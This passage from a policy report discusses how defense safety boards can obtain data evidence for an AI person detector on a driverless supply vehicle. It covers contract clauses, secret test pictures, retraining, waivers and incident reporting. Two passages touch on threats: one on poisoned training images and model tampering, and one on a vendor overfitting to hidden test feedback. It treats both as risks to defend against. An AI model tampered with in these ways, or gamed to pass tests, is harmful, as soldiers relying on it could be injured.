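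A board therefore has no official table showing how much data work an index of 1 or 2 requires. People who might write such a table have at least considered data assurance. Green, a Navy safety engineer, listed a data hazard assessment, a data FMEA and data verification among possible new analyses, and suggested that safety engineers look at the dataset as early as the preliminary hazard analysis.

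The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), which advises government test teams, goes further than the department's safety standard. It warns that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter the output and partly because the output depends on the training data in complex ways. It therefore covers testing of datasets as well as of trained models and the systems around them. It also recommends involving testers from the start of development, when they could still request additional data, such as pictures taken at dusk.

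The guidebook is advisory, though, and leaves fuller treatment of safety engineering and data accreditation to later releases. It can help a test team plan its work, but it doesn't give a safety board criteria for withholding approval.

A 2024 manual by the Pentagon's operational test office, DoDM 5000.101, sets a firmer rule. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that the manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. The manual also introduces data cards, documents that describe a dataset, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Courtney found that each service sets its own thresholds, including sample sizes and acceptable statistical methods, and that the services aren't even required to read each other's assurance cases.

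Differences in labeling can make independent test data misleading. Suppose the Army trains the person detector to draw a box around a soldier's whole body, while the Marine Corps labels only the part that the camera can see. A crate hides the lower 60 percent of a soldier. The detector's box is correct by Army rules, but the Marine label covers only 40 percent of it:

overlap ÷ combined area = 0.4 ÷ 1 = 0.4

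If the scoring program requires at least 0.5, it records a missed person. Courtney considers standard data cards and model cards the most valuable remedy for such mismatches between services.

Congress also required a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025. The policy must address threats such as model tampering and supply chain attacks. The act separately requires a cross-functional team to develop an assessment framework with performance standards and testing procedures. Only the framework is likely to address whether the supply vehicle's pictures are good enough.

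### Writing data evidence into a contract

A safety board can review only what the contractor delivers. According to EverySpec, if a contract cites MIL-STD-882E without naming specific tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory. A program that wants to see training images and label audits therefore has to ask for them in the contract.

Nagy proposes an AI Development Plan as a contract deliverable. It would be separate from the usual software development plan because those plans have no common structure, and several older military documentation standards fell out of use for lack of flexibility. The plan consists of five documents:

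| Document | What it could contain for the person detector |
|---|---|
| AI Justification Report | Why ordinary code can't find people, and why nobody supervises the detector in driverless mode |
| Best Practices Report | Which sensors supply the data, and whether the dataset represents everything the detector must recognize |
| Measurement Report | Scores for the training set |
| Test and Evaluation Readiness Report | Whether the detector and its test data are ready for formal testing |
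| Missing and Sparse Class Tables | How the detector should perform when the usual features of a person are hidden or rare |

Nagy also advises the buyer and the contractor to agree on a dictionary of terms. If they define "completeness" differently, the contractor could claim to have met the requirement with pictures all taken at noon.

The plan's main weakness is that much of it consists of questions. One asks whether an outside source will review the training, validation and test data, and why or why not. A contractor could answer "no, because the data is proprietary" and still have delivered a complete document. The buyer has to turn such questions into obligations. For the supply vehicle, a clause might read:

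*The contractor shall deliver every training, validation and internal test picture with its labels, the labeling instructions, the training code, the settings and random seeds, and a hash of each file. The government may give this material to a reviewer of its choice. The contractor shall update the delivery after every retraining.*

The contract should also say who reviews evidence about deliberate attacks. Nagy does not count attacks on a model as a system safety issue, although they affect confidence in it. A poisoned training image can lead to the same injuries to soldiers as a missing one, so someone has to be responsible for that hazard.

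Many vendors will resist the clause, because a dataset may be their most valuable asset. Recent Pentagon orders give the buyer little leverage. A memorandum the defense secretary signed on January 9, 2026 lets the department's AI office release the department's own data to cleared users with a valid purpose. That office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The memorandum also directs program managers to obtain interfaces documented well enough for other companies to connect their products. As Courtney quotes them, neither provision entitles a reviewer to a vendor's training pictures.

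Congress may ask some vendors for more information. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports on a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The proposal concerns commercial frontier models already in use, so it may well not cover a small company that sells a person detector.

As a compromise, an independent reviewer could inspect the data on the vendor's premises and report the gaps without taking any pictures away. If the vendor refuses, the board should treat the data evidence as missing and not accept a summary in its place.

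### Keeping the test pictures secret

The government can collect its own test pictures and keep them secret from the vendor. But giving the vendor every picture in which the detector missed someone would undo that secrecy.

Reporting only "pass" or "fail" preserves much more of the test's value. The vendor submits one detector before learning anything. The next can depend on one result, so there are at most two versions of it, and the one after that can depend on two results, so there are at most four. Over 12 tests, the number of detectors the vendor could possibly have submitted is:

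*K* = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹¹ = 4,095

The union bound then applies to all of them together. With 10,000 independent test pictures and 95 percent confidence, the margin is:

ε = √((ln 4,095 + ln 40) ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.025

All 12 measured error rates would therefore lie within about 2.5 percentage points of the true ones, compared with 1.4 points for a single test. After 36 tests the margin would be 3.8 points. The government would eventually need new pictures, but one set could last a good while if the vendor learned nothing else about it. The drawback is that the vendor would get little help in finding out what went wrong. The government could provide that help by freely sharing a separate set of practice pictures.

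### What retraining reopens

The old test results don't apply to a retrained detector, but not every change requires the developer to start again:

| Change to the supply vehicle | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|
| 500 new pictures and a retrained detector | Label audit and coverage count for the additions; all hashes; all tests of the detector |
| Higher score threshold, same weights | Tests for missed people and false alarms; braking tests |
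| Different camera | Check that the old pictures still match what the vehicle sees; all tests of the detector |
| Move to a snowy base | Coverage comparison; tests in snow |
| Corrected lidar code, same detector | Review and tests of the lidar code; braking tests |

The first row is the expensive one. Retraining can change every weight, so repeating only the tests related to the 500 new pictures may not be enough, even though a programmer can sometimes limit retesting this way after changing one module. Automated tests on stored pictures cost little to repeat in full, but drives toward dummies on a closed track cost much more. For a minor update, a board might reasonably accept fewer drives, chosen from the conditions in which earlier versions did worst.

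### The pressure to move quickly

The January 2026 memorandum, by contrast, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," in a passage Courtney quotes. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. MIL-STD-882E and the testing manual are not statutes, so on a plain reading the board could waive the level-of-rigor tasks or the rule on independent test data, but not what Congress wrote into the 2026 act.

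The memorandum also calls for the latest models from AI vendors to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set a similar 30-day goal for the department's enterprise AI platforms and keep existing testing requirements in force. A program would be wrong to apply that deadline to a detector that controls a vehicle's brakes, which is very different from a language model that drafts reports on an office network.

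Still, delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose attacks on the supply route kill two drivers a year, and driverless vehicles would prevent those deaths. Three more months of testing would then mean half a death on average. If a hidden fault in the detector would kill one person a year over five years of service, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of finding such a fault is above 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10 percent. A chance that high is easy to believe for a new detector. But if the attacks kill 20 drivers a year, the same delay would mean five deaths, so it would save no lives overall even if testing were certain to find the fault.

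The calculation leaves out some options, such as fielding the vehicle at walking pace while tests continue, but it shows that the memorandum's claim can be right in a hard-fought war without being right on a quiet base. The claim is therefore a poor basis for a general rule, and a waiver should state where and for how long it applies.

Commanders have their own reasons to want reliable machines. If a unit sees a supply vehicle run over a soldier, it will probably stop using the rest of the fleet, and then nobody benefits from early delivery. Careful data work can also save time. Nagy reports that problems with training data already cause significant rework, cost overruns and delays. It is cheaper to discover that dusk pictures are missing during a requirements review than after the final tests.

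The House bill would have the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that influence the use of force, with requirements for testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid revalidation. This is more promising than blanket waivers. For a detector, rapid revalidation could mean preparing a hidden test set and a fixed list of track tests before an update to the detector arrives.

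### Incident reports as evidence from the field

The same bill would create a Pentagon-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. For the supply vehicle, incidents would include injuring someone, operating outside its approved limits, performing much worse in use than expected, or behaving in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The last kind matters most for evidence because near misses are far more common than collisions.

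The program would give analysts a way to obtain logs, system data and information about the model. An official would sort each report by whether it needs a local, program-level or department-wide response. The official could coordinate retesting or limits on use for program-level and department-wide cases. Only department-wide cases would require a written corrective plan and proof that any fixes in it were in place before operational use continued.

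Sorting incident reports by level could go wrong for learned components, because a shared fault can look local. If a vehicle at one base fails to detect a soldier lying in smoke, the report should go at least to the program level, since every other vehicle carries the same weights.

Field reports could provide evidence from the real mix of conditions, which no test set has. If 40 vehicles each pass 50 people a day, they have 60,000 encounters in 30 days. If nobody reports a miss, and every miss would have been reported, the miss rate is below 1 in 20,000 with 95 percent confidence, assuming that the encounters are independent. But if people report only one miss in ten, the absence of reports shows only that the miss rate is below 1 in 2,000, at the same confidence. Underreporting is likely, since a soldier who steps off the track may never know that the detector missed him.

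In the index 2 design, the software can save the camera image whenever the lidar stops the vehicle for an obstacle that the camera's detector did not detect. A reviewer can check whether the obstacle was a person. This records many misses without relying on anyone to report them, although it can't record a person whom all the sensors missed.

Analysts would also need to know how much the vehicles drove. The bill's annual reports to Congress, due from 2027 through 2031, must include the number of incident reports and a summary of trends, but need not include the hours driven or the number of encounters with people. Without those figures, analysts could not tell whether ten reported misses came from 1,000 encounters, which could be alarming, or from a million, which could be reassuring.

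The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), calls the program's definitions incredibly broad and suggests that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models. It also points out that the protection for people who report in good faith is narrow, because it rules out punishment only "on the basis of that report alone." If engineers at the detector's vendor don't trust that promise, the program will mostly receive reports of accidents too visible to hide.

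The program appears to be only a proposal so far, and negotiators could change or drop it. MeriTalk, a trade publication, listed it among the provisions in the bill that the House committee approved in June 2026. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22, but an attempt to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cites the act by its Senate bill number.

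Without waiting for Congress, the supply vehicle's program could use its contract to require the vendor to keep logs, report near misses and turn each confirmed miss into a new data requirement. The government should withhold some of the saved pictures from the vendor and use them to test the next version.
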